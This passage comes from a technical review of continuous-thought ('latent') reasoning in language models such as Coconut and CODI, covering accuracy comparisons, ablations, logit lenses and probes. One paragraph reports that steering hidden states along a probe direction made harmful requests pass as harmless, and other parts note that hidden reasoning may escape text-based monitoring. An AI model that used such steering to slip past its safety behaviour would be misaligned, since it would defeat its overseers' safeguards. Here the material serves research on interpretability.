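A model can train on a written solution in a single forward pass. The whole text is known in advance, so the model can predict every token in parallel. Each continuous thought after the first, however, takes the previous thought as input, so the model has to compute them in order. Training with n thoughts therefore takes n + 1 sequential forward passes, even with a KV cache.

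Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, timed this kind of training on sequences of 128 tokens. They reported that training time grew in proportion to the number of thoughts, and that training with ten thoughts took about ten times as long.

### CODI: learning from a written solution in one stage

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, proposed training without stages. They suspected that Coconut loses accuracy because a model that forgets something at one stage carries the error into the next. In CODI, one model learns two tasks at the same time. As the "teacher", it learns to write out the solution. As the "student", it produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer. The loss has three parts:

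loss = α × teacher loss + β × student loss + γ × alignment loss

The teacher and student losses measure how well the model predicts its text in each task, and α, β and γ set the weight of each part. The alignment loss compares the teacher's and student's hidden states at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:", where the model has finished its reasoning and is about to give the result. It adds up the absolute differences between these states and averages them over the layers. It corrects only the student's hidden states, so the teacher's don't drift towards those of a student that can't yet solve the problem.

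The training data leave out the last written step. If the teacher's text for our sum ended with "48 − 9 = 39", the teacher could copy 39 at the colon, and the student would learn little from matching the teacher. Without that step, the teacher has to compute 39 from 48 at the colon.

CODI also passes each hidden state through a small two-layer network before feeding it back. The student still produces its thoughts one after another, so training remains sequential. As with Coconut, the loss doesn't specify what any single thought should contain.

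### Results on small models

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, using GSM8K and two sets of logic puzzles, ProntoQA and ProsQA. The puzzles give rules about invented categories, such as "Every brimpus is a lempus". A ProsQA question might ask whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus, and the model has to find a chain of links from Tom to one of the two. The average ProsQA puzzle has 23 names and categories and 36 links between them, and many of the links don't lead to the answer.

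Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, repeated the experiments on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, a more capable model with about 1 billion parameters. The table shows their accuracy in per cent, with earlier published figures in brackets.

| Base model | Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No-CoT | 16.8 (16.5) | 87.9 (93.8) | 76.0 (76.7) |
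| GPT-2 | Written CoT | 41.6 (42.9) | 99.3 (98.8) | 74.2 (77.5) |
| GPT-2 | Coconut | 33.1 (34.1) | 99.0 (99.8) | 98.0 (97.0) |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 42.2 (43.7) | 95.1 | 81.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | No-CoT | 30.1 (30.9) | 99.8 | 87.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Written CoT | 59.4 (61.6) | 99.6 | 95.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Coconut | 35.7 (45.3) | 98.8 | 97.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | CODI | 56.0 (55.6) | 93.6 | 99.0 |

Coconut's GPT-2 results replicate well. On GSM8K, Coconut is twice as accurate as answering directly but about 9 percentage points less accurate than written reasoning. On ProsQA, it is about 20 points more accurate than both. The GPT-2 figure for CODI on GSM8K is a weaker check because Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested the published model instead of training their own.

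The one large shortfall is Coconut on GSM8K with Llama-3.2-1B, where they got 35.7% instead of the published 45.3%. They credit the higher figure to Shen and colleagues, who tested Coconut for comparison with CODI, so it isn't a result from Coconut's inventors. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) lists a third figure, 33.2%, for Coconut on a model with 1 billion parameters. Two of the three figures are only a few points above what Llama-3.2-1B scores without reasoning.

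ProsQA is unusual because writing out the steps hardly helps GPT-2. Hao and colleagues found that the model often invents a link that isn't in the puzzle or follows a valid chain to the wrong category. They argue that continuous thoughts prevent these mistakes by keeping several routes open, as in the superposition theory.

Coconut's lead on ProsQA depends on how well the written-reasoning model does. It shrinks to 2.4 points on Llama-3.2-1B, where written reasoning reaches 95.2%. *The Illusion of Superposition* (2026) reports a separate replication, based on a single training run, in which Coconut led by about 14 points on the validation set (99% to 85.3%).

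CODI's results on school maths are stronger. On GPT-2 it roughly matches written reasoning, and Shen and colleagues found that it does slightly better than written reasoning on three other sets of maths problems it wasn't trained on. On Llama-3.2-1B, however, it scores 3 to 6 points below written reasoning on all four sets.

### Tokens and time saved

Continuous thoughts save time because six of them can replace a longer written solution. The table gives the per-question averages that Hao and colleagues measured for GPT-2.

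| Test | Written CoT | Coconut | No-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 25.0 tokens, 0.26 s | 8.2 tokens, 0.09 s | 2.2 tokens, 0.03 s |
| ProntoQA | 92.5 tokens, 0.85 s | 9.0 tokens, 0.11 s | 3.0 tokens, 0.03 s |
| ProsQA | 49.4 tokens, 0.47 s | 14.2 tokens, 0.15 s | 8.2 tokens, 0.08 s |

On GSM8K, Coconut generates about 17 fewer tokens per question than written reasoning does. The difference is small because the written solutions in the training data are bare equations. Shen and colleagues also trained CODI on solutions in full sentences. It then answered 5.9 times as fast as written reasoning, compared with 2.7 times when trained on bare equations. On Llama-3.2-1B, CODI trained on full sentences scored 49.7% on GSM8K, while reasoning written in full sentences scored 54.1%.

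A fairer test of efficiency compares Coconut with shorter written reasoning. Hao and colleagues trained models to skip the first one, two or three written steps without replacing them, and accuracy fell quickly. Accuracy fell much less when they replaced each skipped step with two continuous thoughts.

### More thoughts

On GSM8K, GPT-2's accuracy rose steadily as Hao and colleagues increased the number of thoughts per step from zero to one and then two, as we would expect if each thought adds useful depth. With three per step, accuracy dropped slightly and varied more between runs. The training loss jumped when the model moved to the final stage, which suggests that adding three thoughts at once makes training unstable.

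They also varied the number of thoughts on ProsQA without retraining the model, by ending latent mode after zero to six thoughts. Accuracy rose with the number of thoughts. But the model wrote out whatever steps the thoughts hadn't covered, so the test compares thoughts with written steps and doesn't show how accurate the model would be with neither.

Amos and colleagues used the original Coconut code to train versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on school maths problems. These versions used up to 21 continuous thoughts.

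| Thoughts | Accuracy | Speed relative to written CoT |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32.65% | 3.14× |
| 9 | 33.48% | 2.53× |
| 12 | 31.29% | 2.08× |
| 15 | 32.35% | 1.77× |
| 21 | 32.65% | 1.38× |

They describe this as a modest improvement, but the scores show no upward trend. If they used GSM8K's usual 1,319 test questions, the standard error of each score is about 1.3 points, so chance could easily explain the differences. Every version also scored slightly below the same model trained to answer directly (34.11%). Written reasoning scored 60.50%, and Coconut with 21 thoughts was only a little faster.

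One possible cause is that the extra thoughts become too similar. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that training becomes unstable in both Coconut and CODI as the number of thoughts grows, and that the hidden states collapse into similar ones. It points to SIM-CoT as a remedy. During training, this method adds a second network that has to reconstruct the matching written step from each thought, so each thought has its own target.

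### Larger models

Fan and colleagues state that no earlier method for reasoning in hidden states matches written reasoning on maths in models above 1 billion parameters, and that the gap widens with model size. For Coconut on school maths problems, the published results look like this, in per cent:

| Base model | No-CoT | Coconut | Written CoT | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 16.5 | 34.1 | 42.9 | Hao and colleagues |
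| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1 | 35.7 | 59.4 | Dilgren and Wiegreffe |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.1 | 32.7 | 60.5 | Amos and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 26.0 | 31.7 | – | Hao and colleagues |
| Llama 3-8B | 42.2 | 43.6 | – | Hao and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.4 | 76.1 | 88.6 | Yang and colleagues |

The last row is from *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In these results, the gap doesn't widen steadily with model size. Coconut is 12.5 points behind written reasoning on Qwen3-8B, but about 24 to 28 points behind on the two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. All the larger models have a wider gap than GPT-2, but the studies used different models, training data and numbers of thoughts, so they can't isolate the effect of size.

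Coconut's gain of nearly 48 points over direct answers on Qwen3-8B also needs some caution, because a weak baseline makes it look larger. The direct-answer score of 28.4% is lower than that of the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, probably in part because Yang and colleagues trained on a different collection of maths problems.

Coconut falls much further behind written reasoning on harder problems. On the competition problems in MATH-500, Yang and colleagues got 46.6% with Coconut, 48.3% with CODI and 80.6% with written reasoning. Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, found a similar gap on the same problems. Coconut scored 51.4% and written reasoning 78.2% on an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 61.2% and 83.8% on a 14-billion-parameter model. Yang and colleagues' written solutions averaged about 2,000 tokens, so a short run of continuous thoughts had to replace far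 more work than on GSM8K.

Many of these low scores come from researchers who were proposing a rival method and may have put less effort into tuning Coconut. But Hao and colleagues, who had no such motive, also found only small gains on larger models. With one thought per step and a short training schedule, accuracy rose by 5.7 points on Llama 3.2-3B and 1.4 points on Llama 3-8B. They suggest that larger models have had so much training on text that switching to hidden states is harder for them. Zou and colleagues give a related reason, that a final hidden state is unlike the word embeddings the first layer was trained to process.

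### Methods that close the gap

Fan and colleagues report that a method called LOTUS nearly matches written reasoning on a 3-billion-parameter model. LOTUS adds a block of extra positions after the question for each expected step. It then runs the whole model over all the blocks several times, adding the hidden states from each round to the inputs of the next. For our sum, blocks 1, 2 and 3 would represent the three equations, and the model would refine them in parallel.

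LOTUS differs from Coconut in its training loss, which compares each position after the last round with the matching token of the written solution, so block 1 has to encode "7 + 5 = 12". On GSM8K, LOTUS came within about a point of written reasoning and finished its thinking 2.5 times as fast. Removing either the repeated rounds or the step-by-step targets made it worse. These results therefore support parallel thoughts with a written target, but they don't show that Coconut's looser objective would work at that size.

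Other researchers mix continuous thoughts with written reasoning. Developers now train reasoning models largely with reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of tokens that led to good answers. This is hard to apply to a continuous thought, which has no probability because the model computes it instead of choosing it from a list. Both Yang and colleagues and Zou and colleagues therefore apply reinforcement learning only to the text around the thoughts.

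SWITCH, a model trained by Yang and colleagues, determines when to enter latent mode. They report 89.2% on GSM8K and 79.3% on MATH-500, close to written reasoning on both. But the model still writes about 1,600 to 1,700 tokens per problem, so most of its reasoning remains visible. The MATH-500 score may be too high, because elsewhere the paper gives 79.3% as the accuracy on only the 58% of problems where the model used latent mode, and its appendix reports 72.6% for the default version.

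Zou and colleagues add a small network that makes each hidden state look more like a word embedding before the model takes it as input. After reinforcement learning, their 14-billion-parameter hybrid scored 88.2% on MATH-500, compared with 87.4% for the best text-only version, and took up to 54% fewer steps. This is the best result so far for continuous thoughts on harder problems, though the model can also reason in text and use tools such as a Python interpreter.

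### Deployed models

No developer appears to have said publicly that a deployed frontier model uses continuous thoughts. Zou and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that modern language-model agents still reason in text. They had to extend their own software to run the hybrid, because existing model-serving systems don't support switching between text and hidden states over several turns.

That is only indirect evidence, because the leading developers publish few details of their architectures and run their own serving software. OpenAI's chief scientist gave a "factor of two" for GPT-6 Astra's depth. If that figure covers all the computation between one visible token and the next, it leaves little room for continuous thoughts, because two of them would already triple the depth of a single pass. Nobody outside these companies can check whether their models feed hidden states back, and a model's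 written reasoning wouldn't necessarily show it.

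## Does feeding states back cause the gain? Comparisons and removal tests

A Coconut model differs from a no-CoT model in several ways besides its continuous thoughts. It trains on written solutions, which the no-CoT model never sees, and follows a curriculum that gradually removes them. It has extra positions between question and answer. It may also train for longer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe, for example, trained their GPT-2 Coconut model for 50 passes through the data and their no-CoT model for 25. Any of these differences could explain why Coconut scores higher, so researchers have trained matched controls that change one feature at a time.

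### Coconut without some of its parts

Hao and colleagues included several controls in the original Coconut paper. One follows the same curriculum but removes the written steps without replacing them. Another, pause-as-thought, replaces Coconut's thoughts with learned pause tokens, which keeps the extra positions but removes the feedback. The table gives GPT-2's accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Between question and answer | GSM8K | ProsQA |
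|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Nothing | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Answers only | Pause tokens | 16.4 | 75.9 |
| Last stage of the curriculum only | Continuous thoughts | 14.4 | 76.1 |
| Full curriculum | Nothing | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| Full curriculum | Pause tokens | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Full curriculum | Continuous thoughts | 34.1 | 97.0 |

On ProsQA, the puzzles about chains of links, the curriculum raises accuracy by 19 points even with nothing between the question and the answer. Adding continuous thoughts raises it by only another 1.5 points, to 0.4 points above the accuracy with pause tokens. Hao and colleagues conclude that the amount of computation may not be what limits the model on these puzzles.

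The school maths problems in GSM8K give a different result. The curriculum adds 5 points, the pause tokens 2.5 and the feedback 10, so feedback accounts for more than half of Coconut's lead over the no-CoT model. These amounts depend on each other, though, since continuous thoughts don't help at all without the curriculum.

A better schedule might also make the curriculum more effective. Hao and colleagues list a GSM8K score of 30.0% for iCoT, about 4 points below Coconut. iCoT is an earlier method that also trains a model to answer directly by removing the written solution, but it removes one token at a time instead of one step, and it uses no continuous thoughts or pause tokens. The score comes from the paper that introduced iCoT, so the two training set-ups differ in other ways too, but it suggests that a model without continuous thoughts can do better than the 21.6% in the table.

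### The pause-as-thought comparison repeated

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, retrained these models on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. They added a second control, which keeps Coconut's feedback but disturbs its curriculum. At each training step, this model trains on the current stage with 70% probability and on another stage otherwise. They then tested every model with and without its thoughts or pause tokens. Each cell shows accuracy before and after removal.

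| Base model | Method | ProsQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Pause-as-thought | 95.4 → 95.6 | 26.4 → 21.4 |
| GPT-2 | Coconut | 98.0 → 97.8 | 35.7 → 7.7 |
| GPT-2 | Coconut, mixed stages | 96.0 → 91.8 | 30.8 → 39.1 |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 80.0 → 80.0 | 41.8 → 25.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Pause-as-thought | 99.8 → 99.8 | 26.8 → 3.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Coconut | 99.6 → 99.6 | 33.2 → 12.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Coconut, mixed stages | 99.8 → 99.8 | 51.7 → 49.4 |
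| Llama-3.2-1B | CODI | 99.8 → 99.8 | 44.6 → 23.5 |

When the thoughts are kept, Coconut scores higher than pause-as-thought on GSM8K, by 9.3 points with GPT-2 and 6.4 points with Llama. These results and the 10-point lead in the original paper are fairly good evidence that feedback itself helps small models with arithmetic. On ProsQA, Coconut is 2.6 points ahead with GPT-2 and 0.2 points behind with Llama, so feedback has no consistent benefit there.

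The pause-as-thought control uses Coconut's training curriculum. CODI trains in a single stage instead, so we can't use this control to measure how much of CODI's accuracy comes from feeding states back.

### What happens when the thoughts are removed

Removing all six thoughts from Coconut on GPT-2 changed the outcome on only one of 500 ProsQA puzzles. On GSM8K, the same model answered 391 questions correctly only when it had its thoughts, and 21 only when they were removed.

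The drop from 35.7% to 7.7% doesn't measure only how much reasoning the thoughts do. Without thoughts, Coconut does worse than a model trained to answer directly, which scores about 16.5%. Coconut spent the last part of its training answering after six thoughts, and its weights had adapted to that. Removing the thoughts takes away whatever they computed, but it also puts the model in a situation for which it had little recent training.

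When Aswal and colleagues removed the pause tokens from Pause-as-thought on Llama, its accuracy fell by 23 points, slightly more than Coconut's did. Pause tokens don't feed states back, so a large drop isn't evidence that feedback caused the gain.

When the thoughts are removed from the GPT-2 model trained with mixed stages, its GSM8K accuracy rises from 30.8% to 39.1%. The model may be writing out its working instead, because training kept returning to other stages and so continued to show it problems with a full written solution and no thoughts. Its accuracy without thoughts is close to that of a model Aswal and colleagues trained on written reasoning (39.1% against 41.9% on GPT-2, and 49.4% against 53.3% on Llama). If this explanation is right, the test replaced silent reasoning with written reasoning rather than removing reasoning, so the rise in accuracy doesn't show that the thoughts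 were harmful.

With its thoughts in place, the mixed-stage model also scored 18.5 points higher than ordinary Coconut on Llama. Unless it was writing out some steps in that test too, the order of the training stages affected that model much more than feeding states back did.

### Stopping the thoughts early

A less drastic test is to cut the thoughts short. After zero to five thoughts, Dilgren and Wiegreffe inserted the marker that ends latent mode and forced the model to answer. They compared each answer with the one the model gave after all six thoughts. Suppose the full run gives 39, and stopping after zero to five thoughts gives 12, 41, 39, 40, 39 and 39. The answer first matches after two thoughts, but it changes after three and stays at 39 only from the fourth onward.

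On ProsQA and ProntoQA, Coconut and CODI rarely needed any continuous thoughts to reach a stable answer, while models trained on written reasoning needed 47% to 98% of their written steps. On GSM8K, every model needed at least some of its reasoning, but the continuous-thought models used a smaller share than the written-reasoning models did.

Hao and colleagues found that Coconut's accuracy on ProsQA rose with the number of thoughts when the model wrote out the remaining steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe argue that forcing the model to answer immediately would have shown that it needed no thoughts. If they are right, accuracy may have risen because writing out steps makes GPT-2 worse at these puzzles, and thoughts help mainly by replacing the text.

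This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Coconut solves ProsQA by searching step by step through its thoughts. The model could still search another way, such as while it processes the question. The experiment also does not show whether a model trained from scratch, instead of finetuned from GPT-2, would learn to rely on its thoughts.

### One model with three ways to answer

Removal tests show how a model trained with continuous thoughts performs without them, but not how well the same training could teach a model to answer directly. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained models to answer in three modes: immediately, after written reasoning, or after continuous thoughts. Markers after the question select the mode, and the loss counts errors in all three modes equally. The modes share the same model weights and training data. Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues had used this design in 2025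 to study CODI.

On ProsQA and ProntoQA, Coconut's latent mode was exactly as accurate as its no-CoT mode, and CODI's two modes differed by at most 0.4 points. Coconut's 20-point lead over a no-CoT model on ProsQA therefore disappears when both have the same training.

The GSM8K results are harder to interpret. The table shows latent reasoning's lead (+) or deficit (−) in percentage points. The figures for separate models are differences between the accuracies that Dilgren and Wiegreffe report for models trained in only one mode.

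| Method | Against no-CoT, separate models | Against no-CoT, one model | Against written CoT, separate models | Against written CoT, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | +16.3 | −0.3 | −8.5 | −19.2 |
| Coconut, Llama-3.2-1B | +5.6 | +0.9 | −23.7 | −29.3 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | +25.4 | +5.9 | +0.6 | −3.5 |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | +25.9 | −2.4 | −3.4 | −19.9 |

Coconut's advantage over direct answers shrinks to less than a point, which could easily be chance. CODI keeps a 6-point advantage on GPT-2 but none on Llama. The Llama result is less certain, because Cywiński and colleagues found a 4.9-point advantage for CODI on that model. Either way, most of the 26-point lead between separate models comes from the training.

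In every row of the last two columns, however, latent reasoning is further behind written reasoning in the shared model than in the separate ones. Written reasoning might have improved, but sharing one model may also have made latent reasoning worse. If the written mode of the shared GPT-2 Coconut model is about as accurate as a separate written-reasoning model (41.6%), its latent mode scores only about 22%, well below the 33.1% of a separate Coconut model. Learning three modes together may have kept the model from learning to use its latent thoughts well.

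### Necessity and advantage

Coconut on GPT-2 scores 28 points lower on GSM8K without its thoughts, but the three-mode model does no better with thoughts than when it answers directly. These results don't contradict each other, because they measure different things.

A trained model depends on its thoughts if it does worse without them. The thoughts give it an advantage if it does better than a model that had equivalent training but answers without thoughts. A model can easily depend on its thoughts without getting an advantage from them. Suppose model A learns to compute 7 + 5 = 12 in its thoughts, and model B learns to compute it while processing the question's tokens. Removing A's thoughts ruins its answer, but B gets the same sum right without any thoughts.

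Even a real advantage need not come from feedback, because the extra positions alone might produce it. The comparison with pause-as-thought separates the two.

On ProsQA, continuous thoughts are not necessary and give almost no advantage. On GSM8K, they are necessary to ordinary Coconut models, and the comparison with pause-as-thought suggests that feeding states back adds 6 to 10 points. The three-mode results show that giving a model continuous thoughts and the same training data isn't enough to produce an advantage, but they don't refute this estimate, since their latent mode may be weaker than a dedicated Coconut model.

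### Swapping and disturbing the thoughts

A model could depend on having something in the thought positions without using the information there. Experimenters test this by keeping the positions but changing their contents.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, finetuned four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ProntoQA to reason with either written text or five continuous thoughts. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but replaced the reasoning for each question with the reasoning from a different one. Swapping the written reasoning reduced accuracy from 63–75% to 24–43%. Swapping the continuous thoughts changed accuracy by at most 3.4 points.

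They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on hidden states to find a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They then shifted the states along this direction just far enough that the probe classified a harmful request as harmless. GPT-4o judged whether the response had changed as intended. Shifting the states of the written reasoning worked on 50% of requests with Llama 3 and 58% with Llama 2, compared with 5% and 0% when they shifted the states of the thoughts. The difference was much smaller with Qwen 2.5, at 12% and 10%.

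Zhang and colleagues conclude that Coconut's thoughts are placeholders, but their results may not carry over to arithmetic. They finetuned on ProntoQA, a task on which Dilgren and Wiegreffe's smaller models hardly needed thoughts, and many MMLU questions test knowledge more than reasoning. A swapped written solution contains explicit reasoning for the wrong answer, so we would expect it to do more damage than five swapped vectors. The swapped thoughts did change 8% to 23% of the answers, although the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

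Aswal and colleagues got a different result when they changed the contents of the thoughts on GSM8K. Replacing the thought at each step with the average thought for that step, which carries no information about the question, reduced GPT-2's accuracy more than any other replacement they tried. Small random changes to the thoughts made no difference. On ProsQA, Coconut and CODI remained accurate under all of these changes.

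Zhang and colleagues also tested whether Coconut learns shortcuts. For MMLU, they changed the answer options so that certain choices were correct more often. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, they added a passage before the question. The passage was full of material related to the answer but didn't state it. They report that Coconut relied on the shortcut in both cases. Relying on a shortcut is a fault in the whole model, so these results don't show what the thoughts contribute. To find that out, we would need to know whether a model trained on the same biased data without thoughts relies on the shortcut less.

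### Thoughts and weights in a chess model

Training with continuous thoughts might improve a model even if the thoughts do little at test time. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) argues that this happened in a chess model. Kshirsagar trained Qwen3-14B to explain and choose moves, replaced the written explanation with thoughts in stages, and then used reinforcement learning to reward legal and strong moves. The share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61% during reinforcement learning, but the model did not pick the top choice of Stockfish, a strong chess program, any more often.

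Kshirsagar then disturbed the thoughts in the models from before and after reinforcement learning.

- Replacing the thoughts with one fixed vector, or with noise of similar size, made no measurable difference.
- Removing them caused a small drop. For the later model, this was statistically clear only in a test with ten times as many positions.
- Setting them to exactly zero reduced legal moves to 1% before reinforcement learning and 9% after it.

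Substituting the fixed vector is the most informative of these tests. It keeps the positions and gives the model a plausible input that contains no information about the board. Since the model played just as many legal moves with it, the improvement must come mostly from the weights. The collapse with zeros is less informative, because the final normalisation layer never produces a vector of zeros, so the model was never trained on one.

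This is a study of a single model, and legality is a modest test of reasoning, since a model can check whether a move is legal without planning ahead. The latent model also did better than a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason in words, which played legal moves 52% of the time. But the latent model had gone through extra training stages, so we can't attribute the difference to its latent thoughts. Both models stopped announcing checkmates that weren't on the board, which suggests that the reward caused this improvement.

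### When a model has a second route

Aswal and colleagues object to the idea that a model either uses its thoughts or bypasses them, because language models often contain several circuits that can do the same job. Suppose a model works out the answer to a ProsQA puzzle in the columns above the question and again in its thoughts. The final column may normally read the answer from the thoughts, but read the other copy when we remove the thoughts. Accuracy then doesn't change, even though the thoughts supplied the answer in the normal run.

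They found some support for this on GPT-2. Strongly amplifying a few sensitive directions in Coconut's thoughts changed significantly more of its ProsQA answers than amplifying random directions did, so the thoughts can affect the answer. But the amplification reached up to 100 times the normal strength, and a model may react to such an extreme input even if it doesn't rely on the thoughts in an ordinary run.

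If the model has a second route to the answer, it could normally use its thoughts even though it doesn't need them. This explains the swap test less well, because thoughts from another question should often favour a different answer, so a model that normally reads its answer from them would make more mistakes. A second route also doesn't support the claim that thoughts explain Coconut's high accuracy on ProsQA, since a model that can reach the same answers another way could have scored as well without thoughts.

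### Which comparison answers which question

| Question | Comparison | Main way it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Does the training explain the gain? | The same curriculum with no thoughts | A poor schedule makes the control too weak |
| Does feedback add anything beyond extra positions? | Pause-as-thought | It must copy the training of the method under test |
| Does this trained model need its thoughts? | Removing them or stopping early | The model may be unused to the new format, or may have a second route |
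| Could the same model do as well by answering directly? | One model with three modes | Learning three modes may weaken one of them |
| Does the answer depend on what the thoughts contain? | Thoughts from another question, or an average thought | The model may have had no need for thoughts on that task |

Pause-as-thought is the most direct comparison for testing whether feeding states back causes the gain, but Aswal and colleagues used it only on models of up to about 1 billion parameters, with six thoughts. Larger gains have been reported, such as Coconut's lead of nearly 48 points over direct answers on Qwen3-8B. Without a pause-as-thought model trained on the same written solutions, we can't tell how much of these gains comes from training and how much from feedback.

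## Reading hidden states with lenses and probes

Accuracy comparisons can show that filler tokens or continuous thoughts help a model, but not what the model computes at those positions. To find out, researchers read the hidden states, mostly with the logit lens and linear probes.

### The logit lens

A model normally turns a hidden state into token probabilities only after the last layer. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does the same with a hidden state from any layer and position:

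p = softmax(W_U · Norm(h))

Here h is the hidden state, Norm is the model's final normalisation step, and W_U is its output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary.

Suppose a hidden state has only three numbers and the vocabulary only three tokens. The rows of W_U are (2, 0, 0) for "12", (0, 2, 0) for "48" and (1, −1, 0) for "the". To apply the lens to h = (3, 4, 10), we first normalise h by dividing its numbers by their root mean square, 6.45, which gives (0.46, 0.62, 1.55). The dot products of this vector with the three rows are 0.93, 1.24 and −0.15, and softmax turns these scores into 37% for "12", 50% for "48" and 13% for "the".

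Changing the third number in h from 10 to −10 leaves all three probabilities the same, because every row of W_U has a zero in that place. A later layer might still respond very differently to the change. A real vocabulary has so many tokens that few directions are completely invisible to the lens. But if a model stores a value in a form that doesn't match the value's own token, the lens may still rank other tokens above it. *Reading Between the Dots* adds that the lens misses computation in the attention patterns and works poorly for things no single token can name, such as a goal or an intent to deceive.

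The lens is also unreliable in early layers. Training fits the output matrix to hidden states from the last layer, and earlier layers may represent the same information differently.

Two newer lenses are meant to correct for this. A tuned lens learns a separate translation for each layer, but because it is trained to predict the model's final output, it can favour the answer over the intermediate values. A Jacobian lens estimates how a small change at one layer would affect the last layers. *Reading Between the Dots* fitted a Jacobian lens to DeepSeek V3 and compared it with the logit lens on sums of two atomic numbers. For both numbers and their sum, the two lenses gave their clearest reading at the same layer and position, with accuracies within 2 points of each other.

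### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label y from a hidden state:

p(y | h) = softmax(A·h + b)

The formula resembles that of the logit lens, but A and b come from training on labelled examples, not from the model. A probe can therefore find information in any direction, including that of the third number in our example.

Researchers have to test the probe on questions it wasn't trained on, because its accuracy on the training questions is uninformative. A hidden state has thousands of numbers, so a linear probe trained on a few hundred examples can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones.

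Even a probe that is accurate on new questions can mislead, because it may have learned to do the task itself. Suppose a model has to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and its hidden state stores 74 in one place and 6 in another. A linear function can add those two numbers, so a probe trained to predict the sum could output 80 even if the model never added them.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. In a control task, each word gets a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

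selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a probe predicts elements' atomic numbers with 90% accuracy. We then assign each element a random number and train a second probe of the same kind to predict it. If the second probe reaches 85%, the first has a selectivity of only 5 points and may have memorised the atomic numbers. If the second probe reaches 20%, the hidden states probably contain the atomic number.

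Belinkov (2022), in *Probing Classifiers*, also warns against assuming that a model uses whatever a probe can find. For instance, a hidden state may contain the length of the question even if that information doesn't affect the answer. Even a highly selective probe shows only that the information is present.

### What different claims need

Suppose we read the number 12 from the hidden states of a model computing (7 + 5) × 4 − 9. The table lists claims we might make about this result, from weakest to strongest, and the control each needs in addition to those above it.

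| Claim | Control |
|---|---|
| 12 is decodable | Test the readout on questions that played no part in fitting it |
| 12 is there because of this question | Check that 12 turns up less often for other questions |
| The model computed 12, not the readout | Use a control task, or a readout with no training of its own |
| The filler or the thoughts helped to produce it | Apply the same readout to the model without them |
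| Feeding hidden states back produced it | Apply the same readout to a model with the same training but no feedback |

These controls can't show whether the model needs 12 to reach 39. To test that, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes.

### Two facts and their sum

*Reading Between the Dots* provides the clearest readings from filler tokens, using a two-fact addition task. The researchers gave DeepSeek V3 ten dots after each question and applied the logit lens at every layer and filler position. They ignored every token that wasn't a number, then counted how often the highest-ranked number exactly matched the first fact, the second fact or the sum.

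When the model answered correctly, the first fact was clearest at the first few dots and the second fact at later dots. The sum appeared only in the last layers, just before the answer. Kimi K2 showed the same general pattern, as did DeepSeek V3 with counting or 50 dots as filler. Without filler, the sum was the clearest reading at the answer position, and the two facts were weaker and not clearly separated.

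The exact positions are less certain than the overall order. To save memory, the researchers ran DeepSeek V3 with its weights rounded to 4 bits. When they repeated the test at the model's original 8-bit precision, the clearest reading of the second fact moved four positions later, but the clearest readings of the first fact and the sum did not move.

When the model answered incorrectly, both facts still appeared but the sum didn't. The researchers also added up each number's scores over the upper half of the layers and all the filler positions, after subtracting its average score across questions. The table shows how often the facts or the sum were among the two highest-scoring numbers.

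| Among the top two numbers | DeepSeek V3, right answers | DeepSeek V3, wrong answers | Kimi K2, right answers | Kimi K2, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both facts | 34.0% | 55.4% | 72.4% | 81.8% |
| The correct sum | 21.7% | 2.0% | 11.2% | 0.7% |

The facts rank higher in wrong answers because the sum doesn't take one of the top two places. The researchers conclude that the model retrieves both facts but fails to combine them.

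The evidence that the model recalls the facts is stronger than the evidence about what goes wrong afterwards. The researchers searched for the correct sum, which would be missing whether the model never did the addition or did it wrongly, for example by adding 74 and 6 and getting 81. Searching the filler for the model's own wrong answer could help to distinguish these two cases.

Other tasks can fail at an earlier step. When DeepSeek V3 had to give a letter from the name of a capital, the city's name was among the top two decoded words for 58% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones. For Kimi K2, the figures were 58% and 42%. So some of these errors probably occur because the models don't recall the city.

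To check that such readings depend on the question, the researchers scored each example against the tokens decoded from a different one. On the systems of equations, the value of the variable in the question was among the top five decoded numbers for 95% of the problems DeepSeek V3 answered correctly. The swap reduced this to 1%, so the readout isn't just producing numbers common in the task.

### A single pass spread over many positions

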